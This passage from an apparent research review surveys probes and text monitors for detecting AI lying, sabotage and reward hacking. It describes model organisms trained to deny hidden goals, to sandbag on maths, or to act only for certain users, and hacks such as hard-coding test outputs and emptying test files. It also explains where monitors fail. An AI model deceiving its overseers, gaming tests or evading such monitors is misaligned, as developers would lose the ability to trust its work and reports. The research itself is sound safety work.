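Pooling tokens can make a probe's threshold too low. Suppose the probe scores each reply by its average token score and is meant to flag no more than 1% of harmless replies. In an invented set of 100 harmless replies, 97 have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and three have 10 tokens each, all scoring 2. Only 30 of the 19,430 tokens score above 0, so the pooled method sets the threshold at 0. The probe then flags the three short replies, which is three times the intended rate. To stay within 1%, the threshold has to be at least 2, but then the probe misses every lie with an average score between 0 and 2.

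The correction changes how many lies the probe catches at the stated false-positive rate, but not how it ranks replies. Apollo had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

### Lies unlike the training data

Kretschmar and colleagues published a harder test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. Its lies differ in subject and in the model's reason for lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests new probes on four parts of the collection, describes one in which the model must convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model that has learned the user's gender in training denies knowing it. Kretschmar and colleagues found that Apollo's type of probe had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

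One possible reason is that deception takes several forms inside a model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind improved it by 0.108. They matched the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance could reach it. When Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on the more varied training data from Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, balanced accuracy on prompted lies rose for some models and fell for others, and the median dropped from 0.84 to 0.81.

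Another possibility is that the detectors learned from text the monitored model had not written. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this using detectors with far more capacity than a probe. They got open models to lie in 12 settings, such as acting as a company's press officer or pretending to be worse at chess, then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability recognised another, but detectors trained on other sorts of lie hardly ever recognised deliberate underperformance. Training on text the monitored model wrote therefore does not guarantee transfer. However, these detectors had to answer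 in words, and a probe that reads the activations directly might still do better.

Hopkins and colleagues also had trouble with their labels. They identified candidate lies by neutral elicitation and then had GPT-5 review them, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

### Training models to lie about what they believe

A low score on Liars' Bench or a similar test is weak evidence against a detector if the model isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which seems to give unreliable answers about itself even before it is trained as a model organism. When asked about hidden behaviours it didn't have, such as deliberately inventing citations, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so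 on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained their own organisms on those two Qwen models, both of which reason before answering. Each organism has one of seven hidden behaviours and denies it when a user asks. The researchers dropped one organism that did not lie consistently, which left 13. Two of the behaviours are silently assuming that the user is a woman and silently assuming that the user is a man. The other five are inventing citations in answers about AI safety, promoting itself over rival models, deflecting requests that would increase animal suffering, praising work uncritically when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher, and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English.

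To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions under it. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the transcripts. The researchers then removed the prompt from the transcripts and fine-tuned the model on them, so that it behaved as if the prompt were still there.

The organisms write about their secret in the chain of thought and deny it in the reply. To confirm that the organisms held the belief, the researchers looked for it in their reasoning and discarded runs that showed no clear sign of it. But the organisms had been trained on such reasoning, so they might only be repeating a learned phrase. The researchers checked this with questions that made the belief relevant without mentioning it. For example, the adjective ending in the French translation of "I was very pleased" depends on the user's gender.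 The gender organisms used the gender they had been trained to assume on 60% of such questions with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one, compared with 49% for a similar organism from Liars' Bench. On 94% of questions unlike those in training, including maths problems disguised as interview puzzles, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

This is good evidence that the model organisms use the hidden information in new situations. It is weaker evidence about lies that might emerge in ordinary training, because these organisms learned to lie by imitating a model that was following a prompt.

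### Four detectors on trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared Apollo's probe with three other detectors. The Did-You-Lie probe, which they designed, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?" It is trained on simple questions about which country a city is in, with prompts that tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Without the denials, the probe could learn to detect only the word "yes". A detector from earlier work follows the suspect reply with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The last detector is a text monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reply and the chain of thought but not the system prompt.

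They first tested the detectors on prompted lies about trivia, told by 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Part of this trend for the text monitor may reflect whether there was any reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which don't reason before they answer, and above 0.9 on most of the others.

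The detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on the trained organisms. The table compares their median scores with those for prompted lies told by the same two Qwen models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
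| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The text monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, well ahead of the other monitors. But the researchers had used the chain of thought to check that the organisms held their hidden beliefs, so an organism that never wrote about its belief there would not have qualified. This gave an advantage to a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

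Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself made the lies harder to detect by giving an unmodified Qwen model the gender prompts and instructing it to lie. Apollo's probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. It evidently did not detect this style of lie, in which the model denies knowing something, whether the lie came from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the trained gender organisms.

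### How much of the drop comes from the threshold

An AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52 give very different impressions of the same probe. If the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and best possible balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An AUROC of 0.75 means that d is about 0.95, which gives a best possible balanced accuracy of 0.68. Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. By this estimate, about half the drop came from poorer ranking and the other half from a threshold that did not suit the new data. The calculation is rough, because real scores needn't follow bell curves and each figure is a median over several organisms.

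Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. If the probe's scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flagged 1% of the organisms' honest answers would catch about 9% of their lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The probe's actual result was close to that.

The Did-You-Lie probe had the same median AUROC as Apollo's probe on the trained organisms, so its lead of 0.13 in balanced accuracy came mainly from a better-placed threshold. Follow-up questions may help here because the probe always reads an answer to the same question in the same format, which makes a threshold set on ordinary chat more likely to work on other conversations. Apollo's probe averages over the reply itself, and replies vary much more.

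Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% assurance that it doesn't have a particular hidden goal. They think the detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

### More training data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to improve lie detection by increasing the amount of training data and the size of the probe. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half end in a reply that contains a statement the model believes to be false.

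About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up exchange to an existing dataset. After an honest or lying reply, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant says yes or no. This gives four cases:

| First reply | Answer to the follow-up | Label of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | honest |
| Honest | No | falsehood |
| Lie | Yes | falsehood |
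| Lie | No | honest |

If the cases are equally common, neither the first reply nor the word "yes" alone predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on something that depends on both. This removes a shortcut still present in the Did-You-Lie data, where "yes" appears only after lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and a check with Claude Fable 5 suggested that fewer than 1% of the labels were wrong.

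Four kinds of probe were trained on the same six layers. Two read a single token, using a separate classifier for each layer and averaging the results. One of these uses linear classifiers, and the other uses small neural networks. The remaining two probes read every token of the final question and reply.

The axial probe is a small transformer, the same kind of network as a language model. It repeatedly combines information across tokens within each layer, then across layers at each token. With six layers, a text of 1,000 tokens has 6,000 activations, and comparing each with every other would take 36 million comparisons. Handling tokens and layers separately takes about 6 million.

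The covariance probe reduces each token's activations to a few dozen numbers, then measures the average of each number and how pairs of numbers vary together across the text. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has two with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both average (0.5, 0.5), so a linear probe with average pooling can't tell them apart. But the covariance of the two coordinates is 0.25 in the first text and −0.25 in the second, because the two features occur at the same token only in the first.

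For Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe has 7.3 million parameters and the covariance probe has 3.2 million, compared with about 25,000 for the six linear classifiers together. All are tiny compared with the model's 397 billion parameters.

For most tests, the researchers append a follow-up question and run the probe twice, once with the answer "Yes." filled in and once with "No." The final score is the difference between the two probe scores, which removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both equally.

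More training data produced small gains for the larger models. On Qwen3.5-397B, training on all 152,980 examples in the training split instead of 39,000 raised AUROC on a sabotage test by 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the probe. With the number of examples fixed, drawing them from more sources made little difference. This seems to conflict with Checkervarty's finding that a probe needs examples of each kind of case, but the sources may be less varied than they appear, since 19 of the 28 use the follow-up format.

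### Catching sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent has tools and an ordinary task from a user. In some runs, the system prompt also tells it to pursue a hidden side task that the user did not request. A language model marks the first step that serves the side task. That step and all later ones are labeled positive, while earlier steps and every step of an honest run are labeled negative.

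The probes' best AUROC on SHADE-Arena was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes therefore misranked 1.3% of the pairs of positive and negative examples in SHADE-Arena, and the text monitor misranked 2.3%.

Differences in AUROC this small can hide large differences at a strict threshold. The table shows the share of positive SHADE-Arena steps caught at false-positive rates of up to 1% and 5%. The text monitors are Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol:

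| Agent | Axial, 1% | Covariance, 1% | Axial, 5% | Covariance, 5% | Haiku, 5% | Sol, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50% | 73% | 86% | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 30% | 29% | 62% | 72% | 89% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 65% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 92% |

The probes clearly outperformed the text monitors on Qwen, but on Nemotron at a 5% false-positive rate, both text monitors outperformed all four probes. At 1%, neither text monitor had a usable threshold on Qwen or Nemotron, because each gave its highest score to more than 1% of the harmless steps. Those include steps where the monitor refused the request or its provider blocked it, which the researchers counted as receiving the highest score. On Kimi K3, Sol caught 65% at 1%, the same as the covariance probe.

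No probe design was best for every agent. On Nemotron at 1%, the linear probe caught 46% of the positive steps, more than either of the larger designs, but on Kimi K3 it caught only 16%. A developer would have needed test data from each agent to know which probe to use.

The text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they received the agent's messages and actions but not its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this comparison because future models may stop writing readable reasoning. The test doesn't show whether the probe beats a monitor that reads the chain of thought, which a developer would also want to know for a current reasoning model.

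The best probes detected more than the instruction to sabotage, which, like the sabotage itself, occurs only in the side-task runs. In those runs, the steps before the sabotage starts count as negatives, even though the model has already read the instruction. For Qwen3.5-397B, the negatives are 11,021 steps from honest runs and 5,875 steps from side-task runs before the sabotage. A perfect detector of the instruction alone would rank each positive above all the honest steps and tie it with the other negatives, for an AUROC of (11,021 + ½ × 5,875)/16,896, or 0.83. The best probes scored much higher. The test can't show whether they would catch sabotage that nobody asked for.

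The researchers set the thresholds using the negative steps of the test data, which a developer would not have in advance. The follow-up questions may also have helped the probes by describing what to detect. On BashArena, the researchers asked the model whether it had taken "actions towards a hidden side task". Asking more generally whether it had done anything unrequested lowered one probe's AUROC by up to 0.12.

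It is also uncertain how well the probes work when a reasoning model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation. Few of the training transcripts contain any such reasoning, and the main tests on Qwen and Nemotron removed it before the probe read the follow-up. Keeping it lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron model, leaving the axial and covariance probes close to chance, but hardly affected results on the largest. The probes generally did poorly on smaller models. On Qwen3.5-2B, even the best probe caught only 14% of the positive steps at a 1% false-positive rate.

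Most of FIBS consists of simple, artificial conversations. FAR.AI followed it in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios in several domains, and uses it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes. Such a dataset can cover a wider range of settings than FIBS, but it can't replace cases in which a deployed model chose to deceive someone.

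### Political falsehoods and changed answers

In some of FAR.AI's tests, the same reply could be honest from one model and a lie from another. One of these tests used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90% or below 10%. The probes had to separate these two groups. With the follow-up question, all four probes had an AUROC of 0.98 or more for every model with at least 9 billion parameters.

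These results came from easy cases, because the filter removed 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The labels also depend on whether an answer was false, not on a direct check of what the model believed. But every model also gave some truthful answers, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for the false ones.

Unlike the sabotage test, this one included a threshold fixed in advance, set so that 5% of honest FIBS transcripts exceeded it. On the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe caught at least 86% of the false answers and flagged at most 4% of the truthful ones. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it also flagged most of the truthful answers. The linear probe caught only 17% of Kimi K3's false answers at its threshold, despite an AUROC of at least 0.98.

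The axial probe also did well on exam answers that a hint had changed. With a threshold set in the same way, it caught between 53% and 97% of the larger models' lies, at false-positive rates of 7% or less. The linear probe caught at most 42% when the reasoning was absent.

### Denials of a hidden goal

The hidden-goal test used eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal, which it falsely denied having, and about other organisms' goals, which it could honestly deny having. They removed the chain of thought and asked, "Did you respond truthfully?"

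A baseline for the axial probe is the model's self-report, measured as how much more probability the model gives to "No" than to "Yes" after that question. It needs no training data or probe.

| Hidden behaviour | Axial, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Axial, lies caught | Self-report, lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
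| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails English maths questions | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Recommends one cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The last two columns use a 2% false-positive rate. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91, and the median share of lies caught was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report. Self-report was clearly better on the two gender organisms. The follow-up question may therefore explain much of the probe's success here, because even the model's reluctance to answer it contains most of the information.

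The probe also separated some organisms' lies from their honest answers fairly well on average, but it caught few lies at a strict threshold. For the self-promoting organism, it had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 17% of lies. Detection was weakest for the maths organism under both methods. Including an example of the behaviour in the previous turn raised the probe's AUROC for the maths organism to 0.93 and also raised it for every other organism. An auditor may therefore get better results by having the model perform the suspected behaviour before asking about it.

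Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism to pursue its goal only with certain users. When the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the organism steers its answers about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. In held-out tests, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free-tier users.

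The axial probe caught 94% of the false denials under the enterprise setting, but flagged only 2% of the denials of the same goal under the free setting. One way to describe this is that the model takes on a different persona for each kind of user, and the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, its denial is honest and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers. A lie detector can therefore miss a dangerous goal even if it classifies every statement correctly.

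### Why the two studies disagree

The clearest comparison between the two studies uses the seven organisms they share. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their probes on the organisms' false denials and on honest answers to control questions, as AISI had done. The table shows mean AUROC for each group of organisms, with the median over individual organisms in the last column. The AISI group figures are approximate:

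| Probe | Four AuditBench behaviours | Gender | Maths | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Did-You-Lie probe | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FAR.AI's linear probes, lowest of four layers | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| FAR.AI's linear probes, highest of four layers | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| FAR.AI's axial probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The AuditBench behaviours are those involving animals, flattery, citations and self-promotion. The linear probes in the middle rows were trained on the same data as the axial probe but read one token at a single layer. At the best layer, their median was 0.86, so the axial probe's larger design accounts for nearly half the gap between the Did-You-Lie probe (0.75) and the axial probe (0.94). At the worst layer, the linear probes did no better than the Did-You-Lie probe, so the larger design accounts for the entire gap.

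Training data may explain much of the remainder, since the Did-You-Lie probe was trained only on answers about cities, while the FAR.AI probes were trained on 28 varied sources. But the control questions also differed, and AISI averaged results over organisms built on two base models, while FAR.AI used only the newer one. The Did-You-Lie probe was also applied to the answer to a follow-up question, whereas the axial probe in this comparison was applied to the denial itself, with the chain of thought still in the conversation. The organisms state their secret in that reasoning, so the activations at the denial may carry information that a text monitor could read directly. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, the axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 on these seven organisms.

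The gap between the studies also looks larger because AISI's abstract gives balanced accuracy and FAR.AI's gives AUROC. In FAR.AI's main hidden-goal test, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98)/2, or 0.69. The Did-You-Lie probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.65, using a threshold from ordinary chat. FAR.AI had an advantage because it set a separate threshold for each organism from that organism's own honest answers. The larger probe and training set clearly improved the ranking of lies above honest answers, but at a strict threshold the probe still missed more than half the lies from most of the organisms.

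## Detecting reward hacking

A coding agent can cheat without telling a lie. Suppose a user wants a program that prints the length of the longest increasing run in a list of numbers, and supplies two tests: the list 3 1 2 4 should give 3, and the list 5 5 should give 1. Instead of working out a method, the agent could write:

```
if data == "3 1 2 4": print(3)
if data == "5 5": print(1)
```

An agent could write a program that passes both of its tests but prints nothing for any list outside them. If the agent can edit the test file, it could also delete the tests. These are examples of reward hacking, which *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. Reward hacking is especially harmful in training, because a high score reinforces whatever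 the agent did to get it.

### Where the evidence of a hack is

The hack above is visible in the code, and running the program on a third list would expose it. Other hacks don't show in the code. If a user tells an agent to solve a problem by itself and the agent copies a published solution from memory, the program is correct and passes every test. Only the chain of thought might show that the solution was copied, and if it doesn't, a labeller has almost no evidence of the hack.

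A text monitor can work well when a hack appears in the reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that reading the chain of thought of a model such as OpenAI's o3-mini could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI reported at the time that reasoning models often stated their plans outright, in thoughts such as "Let's hack".

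A model's account of its work can also mislead the labeller. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes skimming the runs of Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, and at first mistaking the verdicts for bugs in the grader. The model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

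The way researchers look for hacks affects which ones they find. *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled agent transcripts from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. METR found these through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of anomalous scores. Keyword searches tend to find hacks that the model mentions, and investigating anomalous scores tends to find hacks that worked. A probe could do well on such a collection and still miss attempts that the model doesn't mention or that fail.

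### Goodfire's direction for cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Leon Bergen and colleagues, reports that a direction found by applying the mean-difference method to simple, synthetic code examples also detects hacking by large agents. The researchers studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agentic benchmarks. Between 50% and 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) contained reward hacking, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that text monitors reading the chain of thought missed.

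If this holds up, it is an unusually large transfer, since a few lines of synthetic code look very little like a long agentic run. Goodfire uses probes because of the scale of monitoring, citing an investigation of security incidents at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read and expensive for a language model to judge. But Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that activations reveal what text monitors miss.

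The hacking rates depend on a broad definition of hacking. Goodfire's examples include models recognising that they are being evaluated, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. The copying is clearly a hack, but a model that reasons about hidden tests could just be writing careful code, and one that recognises an evaluation may still do the task honestly. If labels count such cases as hacks, a probe can score well partly by detecting thoughts about tests.

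Reward hacking rates are much lower for other models and definitions. On a benchmark that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

The rate matters because it determines how many alarms are correct. Suppose a mediocre probe flags 60% of hacking rollouts and 20% of honest ones. When 96% of rollouts contain hacking, the share of correct alarms is

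0.96 × 0.6 / (0.96 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.2) = 98.6%.

At the highest hacking rate, 96% of rollouts contain hacking, so a monitor that flagged everything would be right 96% of the time. When only 1% of rollouts contain hacking, the probe's alarms are correct 3% of the time. A benchmark with mostly hacking rollouts also has few honest ones, so it takes a lot of data to measure how often a probe flags honest work.

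The comparison with text monitors also depends on the labels. When only the probe flags a hack, that counts in the probe's favour only if other evidence confirms it. If that evidence is a sentence in the reasoning, a better text monitor could have caught the hack too, just as word counts beat GPT-5.2 on several of Ivanova and colleagues' tasks. The best evidence would be independent of both monitors, such as a match between the agent's solution and a published one.

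### Evidence that the direction represents a concept

To check that the direction was more than a spurious correlation, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One describes manufacturers designing computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another describes a machine-learning system that was meant to turn aerial images into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it needed in a nearly invisible signal. Goodfire associates the direction with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection.

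This is good evidence against a simple surface cue, because a direction that had picked up only some quirk of the synthetic code should not respond to English prose about speed tests. But both passages are about cheating, and neither was produced by a model that was cheating. The probe might therefore also respond to an honest agent that mentions cheating in its reasoning, such as "I must not hard-code the outputs." Testing this requires rollouts in which a model considers a hack and rejects it.

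The texts with the strongest activations can also be unrepresentative. A monitor's threshold usually falls among moderate scores, where the texts may have something else in common. Reading passages near the threshold as well as the highest-scoring ones therefore gives a better idea of what an alarm means.

### Labels from observed behaviour

*hacktrace* instead labels what an agent did in each attempt. The researchers gave competition programming problems to Qwen3-8B, which had up to three turns on each problem and saw the test results between turns. It could edit the test file in one environment but only its solution in the other. The researchers released 173,561 labeled attempts. Each turn was limited to 600 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long chains of thought.

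GPT-5.4 labelled most attempts using the final files and the test results, including results on 12 hidden tests per problem. A rule labelled the rest honest because they failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. A human annotator, with help from a language model, agreed with the labels on 97% of 305 sampled attempts.

The researchers compared two labels. The attempt label is positive if the files contain a hack, whether or not it worked. The success label is positive only if the program also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, the attempt label is positive and the success label is negative.

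The table shows AUROC in the environment with editable tests. It compares only attempts at the same problem, so a classifier gains nothing by recognising problems that invite cheating:

| Classifier | Trained and tested on attempts | Trained and tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging the eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
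| Ensemble of average and last-token probes | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.149 |
| Word counts | 0.946 | 0.789 | 0.331 |

Three of the four classifiers trained with success labels ranked attempted hacks below honest work. Only 333 of the 2,478 hacks in this test set succeeded, so success labels count the other 87% as negatives. The word-count classifier had the same problem, which shows that the fault is in the labels, not the activations. The problem persisted when the researchers trained online probes on equal numbers of positives from the same problems. AUROC for attempts was 0.941 with attempt labels and 0.435 with success labels. In the environment with read-only tests, where most hacks succeeded, the choice of label mattered much less.

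The researchers' own labelling had a similar gap at first. They sent the judge only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and they skipped very short solutions. They therefore missed 8,413 hacks, including many in which the agent emptied the test file and wrote no solution. Two kinds of probe trained on the incomplete labels learned this error and ranked such attempts below honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20.

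### What activations add to the code

With the corrected labels, the probe that averages the eight highest token scores had an AUROC of 0.987 over both environments. A text-only classifier had almost the same AUROC, 0.985, using 22 features of the final files, such as whether the solution contains the expected outputs. The difference is clearer at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Hacks caught, all | Hacks caught, editable tests |
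|---|---|---|
| Probe | 92% | 71% |
| Text features | 75% | 93% |
| Activations and text features combined | 99% | 98% |

The text features did better where the agent could edit the tests, because comparing the old and new test files exposes most tampering. The combination did best overall, so a developer who can read the final files should use both.

Much of what the probes detect may be the agent's own description of the hack. In 93% of the hacks in the read-only environment, the agent names the shortcut in a comment. The researchers later tested a related attention probe on retrained agents' solutions, excluding any that contained words such as "hardcode", "expected" or "test case". The probe still had an AUROC of 0.980, so it didn't depend on those words, but hard-coded answers look different from a general method even without comments.

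*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment published on LessWrong, gives a more extreme case. It trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic, using a grader that also accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt showed as a hint. The model soon copied the hint every time. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the output matched the hint was 100% accurate. The author then changed the grader to require written working, hoping the model would learn a disguised hack that only a probe could catch, but it learned to do the arithmetic instead.

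Probes have a clearer advantage before the code is finished. The eight-token probe in hacktrace had an AUROC of 0.833 using only the first quarter of the agent's final turn, 0.917 using the first half, and 0.949 using the first three quarters. The probe added about 3 milliseconds per turn. However, these positions are relative to the end of the turn, and the agent may already have written the hack by then, so the figures don't show that the probe can warn of a hack before it starts.

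### Hacks that nobody asked for

Most of the hacks in hacktrace came from prompts that encouraged them. The researchers told the agent that its only goal was to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only environment they told it that printing the expected outputs counted as success. When they removed this permission from the read-only prompt, the agent hacked in only 37 of 4,000 attempts. The eight-token probe caught 73% of those hacks at its existing threshold and flagged 0.1% of the honest attempts. This result is encouraging, but the 37 hacks came from only ten problems.

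The wording mattered less when the agent could edit the tests. It hacked in 19.5% of attempts without the phrase "by any means necessary", compared with 16.3% in the original test set, so access to the test file seems to have been enough for it to hack.

To test transfer between types of hack, the researchers removed one type from the training positives and then tested the same probe design on all of them. Hard-coding means printing the expected outputs, while special-casing adds branches for the visible inputs to otherwise general code:

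| Training hacks | Test tampering | Hard-coding | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| No test tampering | 0.764 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| No hard-coding | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| No special-casing | 0.972 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Removing hard-coding or special-casing from the positive training examples made almost no difference, probably because both put answers to the visible tests into the solution. Tampering happens in a different file, and a probe trained without positive examples of it did much worse. As in Checkervarty's experiments, training examples of one kind helped mainly with similar kinds.

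The best probe design also depended on the evaluation. When trained only in the environment with editable tests, the eight-token probe scored 0.959 on read-only hacks and the attention probe scored 0.671. But on code that Qwen3.5-4B wrote in a new environment, the attention probe did well and the eight-token probe did badly. Cross-validation on the training problems did not predict this failure, because the eight-token design had done better there.

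### What each source of labels provides

Researchers can also label everything a model writes according to how they trained the model, which avoids judging individual attempts. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart, then used it to score copies trained on mixtures of the two datasets. They used Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

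The classifier's average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples in the mixture, but its agreement with GPT-4o's judgements of individual answers was less consistent. F1 ranged from 0.760 (Llama) to 0.907 (Falcon) for the copies trained with 5% hacking examples, and from 0.784 (Qwen) to 0.961 (Llama) for those trained only on hacking. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the method labels every answer from a model trained to hack as positive, even though the model doesn't hack in every answer. The two training datasets also differ in subject and style, and the classifier could use those differences.

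| Source of labels | Advantage | What a probe may learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic code | Easy to produce, with no need to wait for real hacks | Features of simple code, or any discussion of cheating |
| Observed attempts | Includes hacks that failed | Visible features of the files |
| Successful hacks | Hidden tests provide much of the evidence | Whether the tests passed |
| Which copy wrote the text | Nobody has to judge each answer | The style of the fine-tuning data |

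Observed hacking attempts are the best examples for building a coding monitor when a judge can recognise the hacks in the files. They don't help detect a solution that the model silently copied from memory. A direction derived from synthetic examples might detect this if the model represents it as cheating, but the developer would still need independent evidence to confirm that it was a hack.

Wilhelm and colleagues also found that the timing of the signal depended on the model. Llama's scores peaked early in the chain of thought, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that reads only one part of the reasoning could therefore work on one model and fail on the other.

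### Does the model know that it is hacking?

A probe that separates reward hacks from honest work shows only that the model's activations differ between the two. They would differ for any model that processes its own code, because hard-coded answers and a general algorithm are different text. Goodfire's title says that models know when they are reward hacking. To know this, a model must also represent that its code violates what the user wants.

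In the read-only environment, the prompt explicitly allowed hard-coding, so an agent that hard-coded the answers was following its instructions. The researchers still labelled these attempts as hacks because the designer's aim was a general solution. The hacktrace probes learned to flag hard-coding that was permitted and also caught most of the hacks that were not, so detection evidently doesn't depend on the model thinking it is breaking a rule.

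A better control would feed the same code through the model under instructions that either forbid or allow hard-coding. The table gives invented scores for three probes:

| Instruction | Code | Probe for hard-coding | Probe for hard-coding and talk of rules | Probe for violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids hard-coding | Hard-coded | 4 | 4 | 4 |
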